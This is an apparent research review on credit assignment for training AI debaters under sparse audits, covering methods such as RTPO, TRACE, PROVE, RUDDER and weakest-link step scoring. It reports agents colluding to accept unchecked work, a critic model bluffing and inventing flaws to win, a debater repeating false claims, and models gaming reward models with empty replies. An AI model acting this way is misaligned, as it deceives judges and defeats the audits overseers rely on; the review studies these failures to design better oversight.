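Ordinary records of past debates can't replace a replay. Zhang proves that when something relevant is missing from the text, it may be impossible to tell from the records even whether a choice helps or hurts. Suppose A calculates whenever it privately knows the figures, uses an analogy whenever it doesn't, and wins every debate. If calculating without the figures would have lost, calculating is the riskier choice overall. If instead the analogy would have lost in just the debates where A knew the figures, calculating is the better choice. The records are the same in both cases. This problem may affect methods that learn to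 split a final reward among steps from past verdicts alone.

*RTPO* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) splits the difference between a whole-transcript reward and its average, for any turn, into the effect of the turn itself, the advantage or handicap inherited from earlier turns, and luck in what came later. In the example with the table, the penalised debate falls 90 points below the average. For turn 3, all 90 points come from the turn itself. For turn 5 they are all inherited, and for turn 1 they are all later luck. Comparing branches that start from the same state removes the inherited part completely, but only more samples will reduce the later luck.

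RTPO plays one complete episode and saves the state before every turn. It then works backwards from the last turn, sampling several versions of each turn and updating the model before moving to the previous one. The model has therefore already trained on the later turns when RTPO reaches an early one, so a good early turn is less likely to end in a loss because of a later blunder. Averaged over eight tests of mathematics and general knowledge, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 61.7 with RTPO, about 15% higher than the 53.7 it scored with GRPO. The 21.5% in the paper's abstract is the difference between the two methods' percentage gains over the untrained model.

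Much of that improvement may come from RTPO training the model on exactly the text it saw when it acted, rather than from credit assignment. To separate the two, Li and colleagues gave every method the full history. RTPO then averaged 79.1% on the first attempt across four mathematics tests, compared with 78.2% for the best rival. The rivals also assigned credit by turn or by branch, so this comparison doesn't show how much better all these methods would do than a single reward for the whole episode.

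### Turn credit without branches

Branching takes many extra samples, and two other methods do without it. Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, trained agents to answer questions by searching through many documents. After each search or other tool call, a frozen copy of the original model computes how probable the known right answer is, given everything found so far. Let dₖ be the remaining gap after call k, which is the negative of the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, plus a small constant. The next call earns

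credit = log(dₖ / dₖ₊₁)

A call that halves the gap earns log 2, or about 0.69, whether the gap was large or small. One that uncovers nothing relevant earns about 0. The credits add up to the logarithm of the ratio of the first gap to the last, so an agent can't collect more by adding useless calls. TRACE adds this credit to the usual reward for a correct final answer.

On BrowseComp-Plus, a test of long searches over a fixed collection of documents, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 35.6% with TRACE and 30.0% with GRPO. A 30-billion-parameter model scored 42.6% and 36.4%. Tao and colleagues also varied how many later steps count towards a call's credit, since a search may list a document that only proves useful once the agent opens it. Counting a few later steps gave the best score, while the largest number tested lowered it to 28.9%, slightly below GRPO. These results come mostly from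 single training runs, but they suggest that giving early turns credit or blame for too much of what follows can cancel the benefit of turn-level credit.

TRACE needs a known answer, which a developer using debate usually lacks, but an audit might supply one. If the auditor establishes that the drug does more harm than good, a frozen model could measure how much less probable that answer became after turn 3, and A's false base rate would receive negative credit. However, the method would reward a false claim that supports the right answer. If B, who argues that the drug is harmful, invented a much higher rate of bleeding, the right answer would become more probable and B would receive credit. Using the judge's confidence in place of a known answer would be worse, because A's false figure is what convinced the judge.

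Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *PROVE*, studied a setting closer to debate, in which two agents check each other's work. In each of ten episodes, both agents solved a task, exchanged short messages, and then accepted or rejected the other's work. The rules allowed an agent to accept only if it had received the other's complete work log. In the main test the logs were far too long to send, so an agent that followed the rules had to reject. But the feedback marked each verdict right or wrong based on whether the other agent's work was correct, which it was 87% of the time. Agents that followed the rules were repeatedly told they were wrong, and over the episodes they began to accept work they had not checked, which Luo and colleagues call collusion.

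PROVE trains the agents on a different reward, which subtracts 1 point for accepting without the log and nothing for rejecting without it, whether or not the work was correct. Each turn receives the reward of the outcome it controls. A verdict gets its own reward. A message gets the average of the two agents' verdict rewards, since it affects what both of them can verify. The private note an agent writes after each episode gets the reward of its next verdict. Training compares each turn with the same turn in other runs of the same tasks, so a proper rejection can still get a positive advantage in a run that later goes badly.

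On tasks held out from training, the share of episodes in which both agents accepted unchecked work fell from 65.0% to 1.0%, and the agents solved about as many of their own tasks as before. Turn-level credit is only one possible cause of this large drop, because PROVE also replaces a reward that favoured breaking the rules, and Luo and colleagues did not test the new reward given as a single total per run. They did test a version without the credit for an agent's own task. After four of the twelve training updates, that version colluded in 25.0% of episodes in six-episode runs, against 8.3% for the full method, and solved fewer tasks.

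The runs that PROVE compares have different histories, so a turn's credit can still include part of what it inherited from earlier turns. Li and colleagues calculate that, in a comparison among G such runs, a fraction (G − 1)/G of the inherited part remains. PROVE reduces this problem by giving each verdict a reward that depends only on that verdict and the evidence available at the time. A debate developer could do the same if they could specify which outcome each kind of turn controls. This is fairly easy for a turn that states a false base rate, but not for one that only hints at a conclusion.

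### What branching costs in audits

At an audit rate of 1%, eight versions of a turn get 0.08 audits on average. The auditor sees none of the eight in about 92% of groups and exactly one in most of the rest. When the auditor sees one, any other version with the same false rate keeps its win. The comparison is still unbiased, because every version has the same 1% chance of being audited, but it has all the noise of rare audits.

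The branches can show how much a false claim lowers the reward only if the auditor checks all eight. The 100 audits that a 1% rate allows for 10,000 debates would then cover 12 groups, with four audits left over. If 10% of versions contain a false claim, independently of each other, about 57% of groups contain at least one, so A would learn something about false claims from roughly seven of the 12. The auditor would still catch about ten false claims in total, the same as before, but each could now be compared with versions that have the same history, some of them sound.

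However, false claims are unlikely to be independent across versions. If A is very likely to produce the wrong base rate, all eight versions may use it. Each version then loses 100 points, the group average also falls by 100, and the penalty has no effect on the update. Comparing a turn with its alternatives works only if the model sometimes produces a better one.

Auditing whole groups doesn't allow a smaller penalty either. About 99% of groups still go unchecked, and in those a winning lie gets its usual reward. The developer still needs *qP* = 1 and has to keep GRPO's division by the standard deviation from shrinking the penalty.

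The number of audits also depends on the method. With three turns for A and groups of eight, prefix-then-diverge produces eight finished debates per question. RTPO produces 21, because it samples seven new versions at each turn and leaves the original debate out of the update. MT-GRPO branches again from every branch, so the number of debates grows exponentially with the number of turns. Three turns require 8², or 64. Wei and colleagues tested MT-GRPO with two turns, which require only eight, and say that this growth makes it impractical for long tasks.

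Eight debates that branch at turn 3 share turn 1, so the auditor reads 5,100 tokens of A's text instead of 7,200. Branching at turn 5 reduces this to 3,000. The auditor also needs to look up the true base rate only once, however many versions cite it. The method still takes extra work, but the auditor only has to find out whether each debate contains a false claim, and comparing the debates shows which turn made one more likely. The comparison can't distinguish between steps within a turn, so the sound steps of turn 3 still share the turn's penalty.

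### Who should pay?

So far A has paid for A's own false claim. But B failed to notice it, and turn 5 repeated its result.

In Kenton and colleagues' training, Bob's reward is 1 minus Alice's. If an audit brought A's reward down to −99, the same formula would give B +100, and training would strongly reinforce everything B said in a debate where B overlooked the false base rate. The developer therefore has to keep the audit penalty out of that formula and set B's reward separately.

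There is a case for penalizing B as well, because a good objection in turn 4 would have prevented the wrong verdict. Replaying turn 4 with the earlier turns held fixed would measure how much difference that turn made. PROVE similarly bases half of a message's credit on the other agent's verdict. Such methods are still uncommon. Of the 42 that Zhang examined in full, only seven deal with how one agent's actions change another's.

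A penalty for missed flaws could easily punish B for the judge's mistakes, though. Kenton and colleagues trained Bob separately on solutions from a fixed Alice, this time using the true answers. When they rewarded Bob for saying correctly whether a solution was right, Bob learned to do it reasonably well. When they rewarded Bob for bringing the judge to the right verdict, progress was slow, perhaps because the judge was stubborn or its votes were noisy. If B names the false base rate and the judge ignores it, B has done its job. A fairer rule would penalize B only for failing to mention the flaw, but B could satisfy that rule by objecting to everything, unless false objections were penalized too.

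Whether Bob's false claims should be penalised depends on which parts of the debate the developer will use after training. In a post about the study, Kenton and colleagues explain that they would use only Alice's first answer and discard the rest. They compare Bob to a highly motivated defence attorney. Bob may lie, and the debate would still be working as intended if Alice's answers were correct. On that view, the audit penalty should apply only to Alice's first answer. But one model plays both roles, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the roles may interfere with each other's learning. A model that practises lying as Bob could start lying as Alice too, though nobody has tested whether this happens.

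Suppose B challenges the base rate in turn 4. In turn 5, A can repeat the false result and probably win, or withdraw it and probably lose. If the penalty is for having made the claim in turn 3, it is the same either way, so A does better to repeat the claim. Replaying turn 5 would reinforce repeating the claim, because the versions that repeat it would win more often.

The developer could instead fine only the claims that A still maintains at the end. If *qP* = 1, repeating the claim then brings a win worth 1 point and an expected fine of 1 point, while withdrawing it brings a loss worth 0 and no fine. Both options total zero, so any larger fine favours withdrawal. But A could then make false claims without penalty by withdrawing them whenever B objected. A small fixed fine for the original claim would discourage that. Deciding which claims to fine, and by how much, is part of designing the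 reward and can't be left to a method of credit assignment.

Kenton and colleagues set rules that give Alice no reason to withdraw anything. In the runs with a rebuttal, they told Alice to argue as hard as possible against Bob's critique, and told the judge to decide solely on the original answer.

### Critics that invent flaws

Bob's behaviour in these experiments shows how a sound turn can be blamed. The usual instructions told Bob to be an honest broker who confirms correct solutions. But Bob's reward rose whenever the judge rejected Alice's solution, and Bob learned to follow the reward instead of the instructions. Bob often conceded that a solution was right early in training, but rarely did by the end. Some of Bob's objections concerned steps that Alice really had skipped, and others were quibbles about the wording of the problem, such as whether a number was meant to be real or complex,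 but against the weakened judge Bob mostly bluffed.

Suppose A uses the true base rate in turn 3, and B falsely replies that A has misread the trial. If the judge believes B, A's sound turn scores lower than versions of the turn that drew a more honest reply. If such bluffs occur at random, their effect averages out, like other luck in later turns. But if they work better against calculations than against analogies, perhaps because a calculation offers more details to dispute, A will learn to calculate less. Replaying the turn doesn't prevent this, because a sound calculation that regularly loses to bluffs does lower A's reward.

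Limiting the length of Bob's replies controlled the problem. In early runs without a limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques until he won almost every debate, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues then set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words and deducted points in proportion to any excess. Bob could still reason in private at any length. Training was similarly stable under all three limits, although at 150 words Bob used more bold type and emphatic language and occasionally dominated.

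A word limit also restricts honest critics. Kenton and colleagues note that it can keep Bob from explaining a subtle error well enough for the judge to follow, in which case Alice's false claim goes unpunished. Invented quotations are easier to deal with directly. In every debate, a program could search Alice's turn for the words Bob quotes, much as Luo and colleagues use text matching to check whether a log has arrived, and penalize Bob's turn if the words are missing, without waiting for an audit. A false charge that Alice skipped a step is harder to check, because someone has to read the solution to see that the step is there.

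## Can the flawed step be inferred from audit verdicts alone?

An auditor who checks every claim in a transcript will usually know which one is false, but the developer may have stored only whether the transcript passed or failed. At an audit rate of 1%, 99 in every 100 debates have no verdict. A model trained on past verdicts might help with both problems by estimating which step made a failure likely, including in debates that nobody audited. This method, called return decomposition, learns to split one end-of-episode reward into a share for each step. It needs no replays, but many different splits fit the same verdicts, and some of them penalize sound steps.

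### Predicting the audit after every turn

Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, trained a network to predict the final reward of an episode from every prefix, meaning everything that has happened up to a given step. Each step then receives the change in the prediction:

share of step t = g(steps 1 … t) − g(steps 1 … t−1)

where g is the predicted final reward. If the predictions are accurate, a turn in a debate pays only for the risk it added.

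Suppose a predictor trained on past audits reads the drug debate. Before A speaks, it puts the chance of a failed audit at 10%. With a penalty of 100 points, the shares are:

| Stage of the debate | Predicted chance of a failed audit | Share of the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Before A speaks | 10% | 10 |
| After turn 1 | 12% | 2 |
| After turn 3 | 80% | 68 |
| After turn 5 | 82% | 2 |
| The audit fails | 100% | 18 |

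The starting risk of 10 points and the 18 points that the predictor missed don't belong to any turn. Arjona-Medina and colleagues add this kind of remainder as an extra reward after the last step, so that the shares always add up to the real reward. A's sound opening now receives a penalty of 2 points instead of 100.

Turn 1's penalty is this small only if training gives each turn its own share and ignores the later ones. If the later shares count too, turn 1's penalty is 2 + 68 + 2 + 18 = 90 points, the same as when training subtracted a baseline. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that splitting the reward leaves the best policy unchanged, however bad the predictor is, but the proof depends on counting the later shares and the remainder. Ignoring them removes a lot of noise, but it is safe only if they average zero from every point onwards, which requires an accurate predictor.

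Adding the method to PPO led to higher final scores than plain PPO on 29 of 52 Atari games and lower scores on 23. The method helped most in games with long delays between actions and rewards. In *Bowling*, where the score comes only at the end, it assigned the reward to the moves that steered the ball into the pins.

Learning a good split can take many episodes with known outcomes. Selvakumar (2026), in *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking*, ran RUDDER on a simulated watch-repair business in which one decision at the start determines the return 50 steps later. Over 20 runs, RUDDER needed 3,327 episodes on average to learn the task, and in one run it needed 10,936. A rival method that uses statistical tests to find which parts of the situation the agent controls needed 1,532. At a 1% audit rate, getting 3,327 verdicts would take more than 330,000 debates. A language model that already knows some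 medicine and statistics might need fewer verdicts, but debates are also far more varied than the watch task, which describes each situation in eight numbers.

### When the predictor blames calculation

Suppose that most of the debates that failed audits in the training data happened to contain calculations. The predictor has learned to associate calculations with failure, so its estimate jumps from 12% to 60% as soon as A starts one, whatever the figures. In another debate about the drug, A uses the true base rate and the auditor finds nothing wrong. The predictions run 10%, 12%, 60% and 62%, so turn 3 receives a 48-point penalty, and the remainder is a credit of 62 points after the last turn.

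If training counts only each turn's own share, A loses 48 points for turn 3, a sound calculation in a debate that passed its audit. A would have lost nothing under a penalty on the whole transcript. Adding the later shares corrects this, since turn 3 then gets −48 − 2 + 62 = +12, but it also brings back the noise that RUDDER was meant to remove.

A predictor with only ten failed audits to learn from can easily pick up such a pattern by coincidence. If the developer penalizes whole transcripts, that coincidence affects ten debates, but if the developer uses the predictor to score all 10,000 debates, it affects every calculation in them. If calculations really do fail more audits, even a perfect predictor will raise its estimate when A begins to calculate.

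Arjona-Medina and colleagues warn that their method can introduce spurious rewards whenever the prediction changes but the true expectation doesn't. They used a recurrent network with a memory, partly because its prediction tends to stay the same until it stores something new. Another problem is what they call explaining away. A late state often sums up what went before, so a network can predict the outcome from that state and give no credit to the action that caused it. In the drug debate, turn 5 repeats the false result of turn 3, so a network could base its prediction on turn 5 and assign none of the penalty to turn 3. To prevent this, they feed the network only the differences between successive states.

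Debate adds a complication because an opponent speaks between A's turns. If the predictor becomes suspicious of the base rate only when B objects to it in turn 4, the predicted risk jumps in that turn. A's false claim then receives almost no penalty, and the developer has to decide what to do with the large penalty assigned to B's correct objection.

### Why shares that add up misjudge an argument

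Other methods skip the running prediction and look directly for step rewards that add up to the observed totals. Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, estimate them by least squares, choosing the rewards r that minimise

Σ (total for the episode − Σ r(step))²

where the outer sum runs over past episodes and the inner one over the steps in each. In practice they also add a small term that keeps the estimates from growing too large.

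A sum is the right model for many tasks. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, give the examples of how far a robot runs, how long a journey takes and how many products a factory makes. An audit works differently, because one false claim is enough to fail it and a second doesn't double the penalty. Take four audited transcripts built from two false claims, X and Y, and a sound calculation, S:

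| Transcript contains | Penalty |
|---|---|
| X and S | 100 |
| Y and S | 100 |
| X and Y | 100 |
| S alone | 0 |

From the first three transcripts, least squares assigns 50 points to each of X, Y and S. This fits the data perfectly but penalizes the sound calculation as much as the false claims. Adding the fourth transcript lowers S's share to about 29 points and raises X's and Y's to about 57 each. The correct answer, 100 for each false claim and nothing for S, fits worse because it predicts a penalty of 200 for the transcript with both false claims. A rule that penalizes a transcript only for its worst step fits all four exactly.

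A developer could make the sum correct by penalizing each false claim separately. But the false base rate, the conclusion A drew from it and the repetition in turn 5 might then count as three offences. The auditor would also have to find the false claims in order to count them.

In *Learning Guidance Rewards with Trajectory-space Smoothing*, Gangwani, Zhou and Peng (2020) use a simpler rule that requires no extra network. A step's reward is the average total reward of all past episodes that contained it. They call this "non-committal". Over thousands of episodes in a grid world, it produced sensible directions along the route to the goal. In the four transcripts above, it gives X and Y 100 points each and S 67, because two of S's three transcripts failed. The rule likewise penalizes a style of argument for often appearing alongside false claims.

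Ren and colleagues found a compromise between averaging and least squares. Their model predicts an episode's total by scaling up its predictions for K randomly chosen steps out of T. They prove that this adds a term to the least-squares loss that penalises variation among the values predicted for one episode's steps. The method reduces to averaging when K = 1 and to least squares when K = T. The extra term is useful because there are far fewer totals than steps, so many ways of dividing the totals among the steps fit the data, and the term favours a smooth one. A smooth division suits a simulated robot that is rewarded a little for every stride, but not a transcript in which one sentence out of thirty is false.

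*Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to fitting an argument. It cuts each episode in two at a random point and learns a value for each piece, so that the two values add up to the total. A step's reward is the difference it makes to the value of the opening piece. The value of a piece doesn't have to be a sum over its steps, so an opening with two false claims can have the same value as an opening with one. But the values of the two pieces must still add up to the total. If X comes before the cut and Y after it, each piece deserves 100 points on its own, which makes 200 together.

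Learning from a single pass-or-fail verdict is also possible in principle. *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2021) proves that an agent can learn efficiently from one good-or-bad label per episode, provided that the labels come from a model whose general form is known. Research on safe control faces a problem similar to that of audits, because an evaluator may label only a whole run as unsafe. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024) treats such verdicts as noisy labels for the individual states and trains a classifier on them. The resulting agent performed nearly as well as one given the true costs. *TraCeS* (2025) also uses labels on whole runs to learn how much blame to assign to each moment. Both papers used simulated control tasks, where an agent repeatedly meets similar states in both safe and unsafe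 runs.

### Scoring an argument by its worst step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, replaced the sum with a minimum. They started with a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution, and defined the return from step t onwards as

Gₜ = min(rₜ, …, rₙ) if t ≤ w, and Gₜ = 0 if t > w

where r is a step's score, n is the number of steps and w is the step with the lowest score. Suppose the model gives the four steps of A's calculation the following scores:

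| Step of turn 3 | Score | Return as a sum | Return as a minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on heart attacks | 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.9 |
| Rate of bleeding | 0.8 | −0.4 | −0.9 |
| False base rate | −0.9 | −1.2 | −0.9 |
| Conclusion | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |

With the sum, the opening step gets a positive return even though the argument fails, and A could raise that return further by adding more safe statements. Using the minimum removes the benefit of padding. It also puts no penalty on the conclusion that inherited the error, but the two sound steps before the flawed one still receive the full penalty. Cheng and colleagues justify this by arguing that the earlier steps led the model to the bad one. Applied to the whole debate, the rule would remove the penalty from turn 5 but leave all of it on turn 1, where it would cancel out over many debates as before.

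To put this into existing training code, they multiply each score by a weight:

rᵢ* = rᵢ · exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T)

Low scores get high weights. At the temperature used, T = 0.1, the false base rate in the example gets more than 99% of the weight, so the sum of the weighted scores is almost equal to the minimum score.

Cheng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with sums and with the minimum. With sums, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the model averaged about 30% on five tests, down from 39.5% before training. With the minimum, training stayed stable for over 200 steps. They report an average of 49.3% for the minimum, but the five scores they list average 48.3%, the same as for a model rewarded only for right answers. The model trained with the minimum reached that level in about 30% of the training steps the other model needed. When they also checked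 the final answers to a tenth of the problems, the average rose to 53.3%. Nearly all of that gain comes from nine more correct answers on one 40-question test.

The process reward model gave high scores to steps in which the model being trained planned its approach, and low scores to wrong steps in the solution. When training used the sum of these scores, the model collapsed into planning at length and never solving the problem, which avoided errors in the solution. A debater might similarly avoid errors by leaving out its calculations.

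The minimum only delayed this. In every run that relied on the process reward model alone, the model eventually learned to write empty answers, or replies such as "Thank you", which contain no wrong step. A debater who says nothing would lose the debate, so the judge's verdict limits this. But it doesn't stop a debater from replacing checkable claims with vague ones that persuade the judge equally well. Checking the answers to a tenth of the problems did prevent the collapse into empty replies, which suggests that a developer who penalises debaters based on a model's estimates should keep some real audits. But that rate is much higher than 1%, and doubling the process rewards still caused a different collapse, into endless repetition.

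Cheng and colleagues trained their process reward model on steps that human annotators had labelled. The minimum rule is therefore only a way to use step scores, and the developer still has to obtain them separately.

### Learning step scores from pass or fail

In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) learn the scores from verdicts on whole solutions. They treat the task as multiple-instance learning, in which each label applies to a group of items, called a bag, and the learner has to infer which items are responsible for the label. For example, a medical scan labelled "tumour" is a bag of small image patches, only a few of which show the tumour.

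In their version, each solution is a bag whose members are its prefixes. A prefix counts as flawed if it contains an error, so every prefix longer than a flawed one is also flawed. The first error is the step that turns a sound prefix into a flawed one. A bag fails if any of its prefixes is flawed. This rule holds by definition for an audit, since one false claim is enough for the penalty. It fits mathematics less well, because a solution sometimes reaches the right answer through a mistake.

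The model outputs a probability pₜ that each prefix is flawed, and training compares some combination of these probabilities with the verdict. When Jia and colleagues used the largest probability, the model soon gave probabilities near zero to every prefix except the last, which contains the whole solution and is enough to predict the verdict. Its ability to locate errors improved for a while and then collapsed.

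They replaced the maximum with a weighted average in which suspicious prefixes count for more:

p̂ = Σ wₜ pₜ, where wₜ = exp(pₜ/α) / Σⱼ exp(pⱼ/α)

As the temperature α approaches zero, this becomes the maximum, and as α grows it becomes a plain average. Take the four steps of A's calculation, with the error in the third, and suppose the model assigns each prefix a probability of either 0 or 1:

| Prefixes the model flags | Maximum | Weighted average, α = 1 |
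|---|---|---|
| Only the last | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| The third and fourth (correct) | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| All four | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The transcript failed, so the best possible prediction is 1.00. The maximum is the same for all three patterns, so the model can learn whichever is easiest. The weighted average penalizes the model for waiting until the last prefix to flag a flaw. But it also rewards flagging everything, including the two sound steps, and only transcripts that passed can correct that.

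Jia and colleagues trained models on about 445,000 mathematical solutions, labeled only by whether the final answer was right. They tested the models on ProcessBench, where the task is to find the first wrong step in a solution, if there is one. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on sound ones.

| Base model | Weakest-link method | Best rival without human step labels |
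|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion parameters | 37.6 | 30.9 |
| Qwen mathematics model, 7 billion parameters | 40.2 | 38.1 |

The rival method in the lower row also needs an estimate of where each first error lies, which takes many trial continuations of every solution. The weakest-link method doesn't need this estimate, but it is far from reliable at finding errors. On the hardest of the four problem sets, the 7-billion-parameter model recognised 85% of the sound solutions but found the first error in only 11% of the flawed ones. The rival method did better on the two hardest sets.

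Jia and colleagues acknowledge that models trained on human step labels still perform better. The process reward model that Cheng and colleagues trained on such labels scored 57.5 on the same test, 17 points more, with a similar base model but different training data. The gap is much smaller when the models are trained on the same solutions. Jia and colleagues took 30,000 solutions with human step labels, replaced the step labels with a single label for whether the solution contained any error, and trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the result. It scored 64.3, close to the same model trained on the step labels. An audit verdict is more like these single labels than like a check of the final answer, because the auditor has examined the steps.

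The method also worked outside mathematics. On questions from 14 fields, including law and health, it scored 46.0, compared with 49.5 for the model with step labels. But it wrongly found an error in two thirds of the sound solutions, and the model with step labels did so nearly as often. If a developer used either model to assign a 100-point penalty in every debate, most of the sound arguments would receive it.

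Audits would also take a long time to supply enough data. Half of the 30,000 solutions contained an error. A developer would need 150,000 audits to collect as many failures if 10% of audited debates fail, and 15 million debates if 1% are audited. Some of this data could come from mathematics or from earlier training runs. It would also help if auditors passed or failed each turn separately, a modest change that would shrink the bag from a whole transcript to a single speech. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (2025) studies agents that receive a verdict for each of several equal segments instead of one for the whole episode.

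Debaters sometimes withdraw a claim, which breaks the rule that a flawed prefix stays flawed. Jia and colleagues suggest deleting withdrawn claims and scoring what remains, but they haven't tested this. They also haven't used their model's scores to train another model, and they expect reward hacking to be a problem.

### Passed audits clear sound steps

In the table above, flagging A's two sound steps improves the prediction for the failed transcript from 0.73 to 1.00. If the same two steps open a debate that passes, flagging them produces a predicted risk of 0.73 where the right answer is 0. Under the usual loss for yes-or-no predictions, the improvement lowers the loss by about 0.31 and the mistake raises it by about 1.31. Flagging the sound steps therefore reduces the total loss when they appear in failed transcripts more than about four times as often as in passed ones. With α = 0.2,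 the ratio must exceed about 750.

Jia and colleagues prove a general version. For every set S of sound prefixes that ever occurs, there has to be a fixed limit M such that

P(transcript fails and contains a prefix in S) / P(transcript passes and contains a prefix in S) ≤ M

If this holds and α is small enough, the loss has a single minimum, at the true labels. The larger M is, the smaller α has to be, and a very small α concentrates the training signal on one prefix, as the maximum does. The proof assumes unlimited data and the best possible classifier, so it doesn't guarantee that training will find the true labels.

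A sound step that appears only in failed transcripts makes the ratio infinite. No choice of α can clear the step of blame, because the verdicts would be the same if it were false. This would happen to a sound opening that A always follows with a false claim. It could also happen to a whole style of argument, such as calculation, if every calculation in the audit records came from a failed debate.

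The remedy is to keep the audits that passed. Of 100 audited debates, about 90 pass, and if A calculates soundly in 27% of all debates, about 27 of the audited ones contain a calculation that passed a full check. A developer who keeps only the failures discards the evidence that calculation is harmless. Auditing suspicious transcripts instead of random ones would also reduce the number of passes.

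Rare styles are harder to clear of blame. If A uses a style in 1% of debates and 90% of those uses are sound, there is about a 40% chance that the style passes in none of the 100 audits. Penalties can make a style rarer, so a style penalized through bad luck can also become harder to clear.

A pass is less informative when the auditor is less thorough. Jia and colleagues tested this by replacing a fifth of the passed solutions with flawed ones still labelled as passed, and the score fell only from 64.3 to 62.0. An auditor's mistakes are likely to be less evenly spread than these. An auditor who catches most false calculations but few misleading analogies will pass many debates that rest on a bad analogy. The model will then learn to treat such analogies as sound, and more data from the same auditor would not correct this.

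### What the records cannot settle

RUDDER is meant to measure how much a choice changed the risk of failure, but some records can't reveal this, no matter how many are collected. Zhang's proof about missing information applies to audit verdicts as well as to wins. Suppose again that a debater calculates only when it privately knows the figures, and that it knows them half the time and passes every audit. Choosing to calculate might raise its chance of passing by 50 percentage points or lower it by 50, and no method that uses only the text, the choices and the verdicts can determine which.

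The result matters less for the weakest-link method, which is used to judge whether a step is false, because the true base rate is 20 in 1,000 whatever A privately knew. But a developer who wants to know whether penalties are driving A away from a useful style needs to know the effect of the choice.

According to Zhang, past records can show that effect under two conditions. A must sometimes make each choice in the same recorded situation, and given that situation, the choice must be unrelated to how well either option would have turned out. Saving A's private reasoning with the transcript might help with the second condition. Short of replaying turns from the same starting point, a more dependable way to meet both is to flip a real coin in some debates and tell A to calculate or not based on the result. With 50 audits in each group and a failure rate near 10%, the difference in failure rates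 would have a standard error of about six percentage points, so a single batch of 100 audits could detect only a large effect.

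## What happens when the auditor marks the false step?

An auditor who gives the drug debate a failing verdict has already found the false base rate, so noting where it is takes almost no extra work. That note is a process label, a mark of whether an individual step is correct. With it, the developer doesn't have to infer the flawed step from verdicts, but still has to decide which of A's words to penalize. The choice matters because a debater may learn to phrase its claims so that the mark covers less of them.

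### People marking mathematics

Most research on process labels concerns mathematics. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) showed annotators school-level problems, reference solutions and a model's own attempts, and asked them to identify the first major mistake in each attempt. A major mistake was a false statement, or a step that the model would have to undo to reach the right answer. The steps before the mistake counted as correct, and the mistake and all later steps counted as incorrect.

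They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to help choose among 96 attempts at each problem. Of the chosen solutions with right answers, 3.5% contained a mistake, compared with 11.4% with majority voting. A reward model trained only on whether final answers were right did nearly as well, at 4.4%, and the raters disagreed too often for the difference between the two models to mean much. On simple problems, labeling each step was therefore little better than labeling only the final answer.

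Step labels helped more on harder problems. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues collected 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. Annotators marked each step positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for steps that were subtly misleading, or valid but unhelpful. On 234 recent exam questions, a reward model trained on the step labels picked a right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for one trained on final answers. The two models had different training data, but step labels also did better in a smaller experiment that trained both kinds of model on the same solutions. The reward models were only used to choose among finished solutions, so the results don't show how step labels work as penalties in training.

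Lightman and colleagues used labels only up to the first incorrect step. They point out that when no final answer is easy to check, deciding whether a solution is correct amounts to finding its first mistake. An auditor of debates is in the same position, so marking the first false claim takes almost no extra work, but marking every later one requires reading the rest of the debate.

### Labels without annotators

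In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced the annotators with a second model. This model continues the solution from each step eight times, and a program compares each final answer with the known one. In the version they used for training, a step is labelled good if at least one continuation reaches the known answer. A 7-billion-parameter model that received a reward after every step solved 84.1% of a set of school problems and 33.0% of a harder set. When it received only one reward at the end, from a model trained on final answers, it solved 81.8% and 31.3%.

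Such a label measures whether the solution can still succeed. A false step gets a good label if a continuation happens to correct it, and a sound step gets a bad one if the problem is too hard for the model writing the continuations.

Running eight continuations from every step of a 32-step solution takes 256 continuations. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, reduced this number with a binary search. Their method, OmegaPRM, starts at the midpoint of a failed solution. If any continuation from there reaches the right answer, the first error must be in the second half. Otherwise, it is probably in the first. The search then splits that half in the same way. In their example, a quarter of the continuations from step 4 succeed, then half of those from step 6, then none from step 7, so step 7 contains the error.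 A 32-step solution needs only five checks, or 40 continuations at eight per check. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes a variant that chooses its starting point based on the question's difficulty, which can avoid another check.

The search needs every check to be right, because one wrong result sends it into the wrong half. If each check independently had a 5% chance of being wrong, five checks would all be right only about 77% of the time.

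### Debate has no answer key

Both methods compare continuations with a known answer, but a developer who knew the answer would have little need for a debate. The judge's verdict is a poor substitute for that answer. If A continues the drug debate many times from the false base rate, it wins most of the time, so the false step gets a good label. The true step gets a bad label because A usually loses when it continues from the true rate.

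Labeling steps by the auditor's conclusion doesn't work well either. If the audit establishes that the drug does more harm than good, no continuation in which A keeps defending the drug can reach the right answer. Every step of A's case would get a bad label, including the true statement that the drug cuts heart attacks by a quarter. B could invent a bleeding rate and still get a good label for that step, because B's case ends at the right conclusion.

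The binary search also wouldn't save an auditor any work. Testing 16 steps with a continuation takes no more work than testing one, but an auditor has to check all 16 to clear them. Reading in order and stopping at the first false claim never takes more checks than the binary search.

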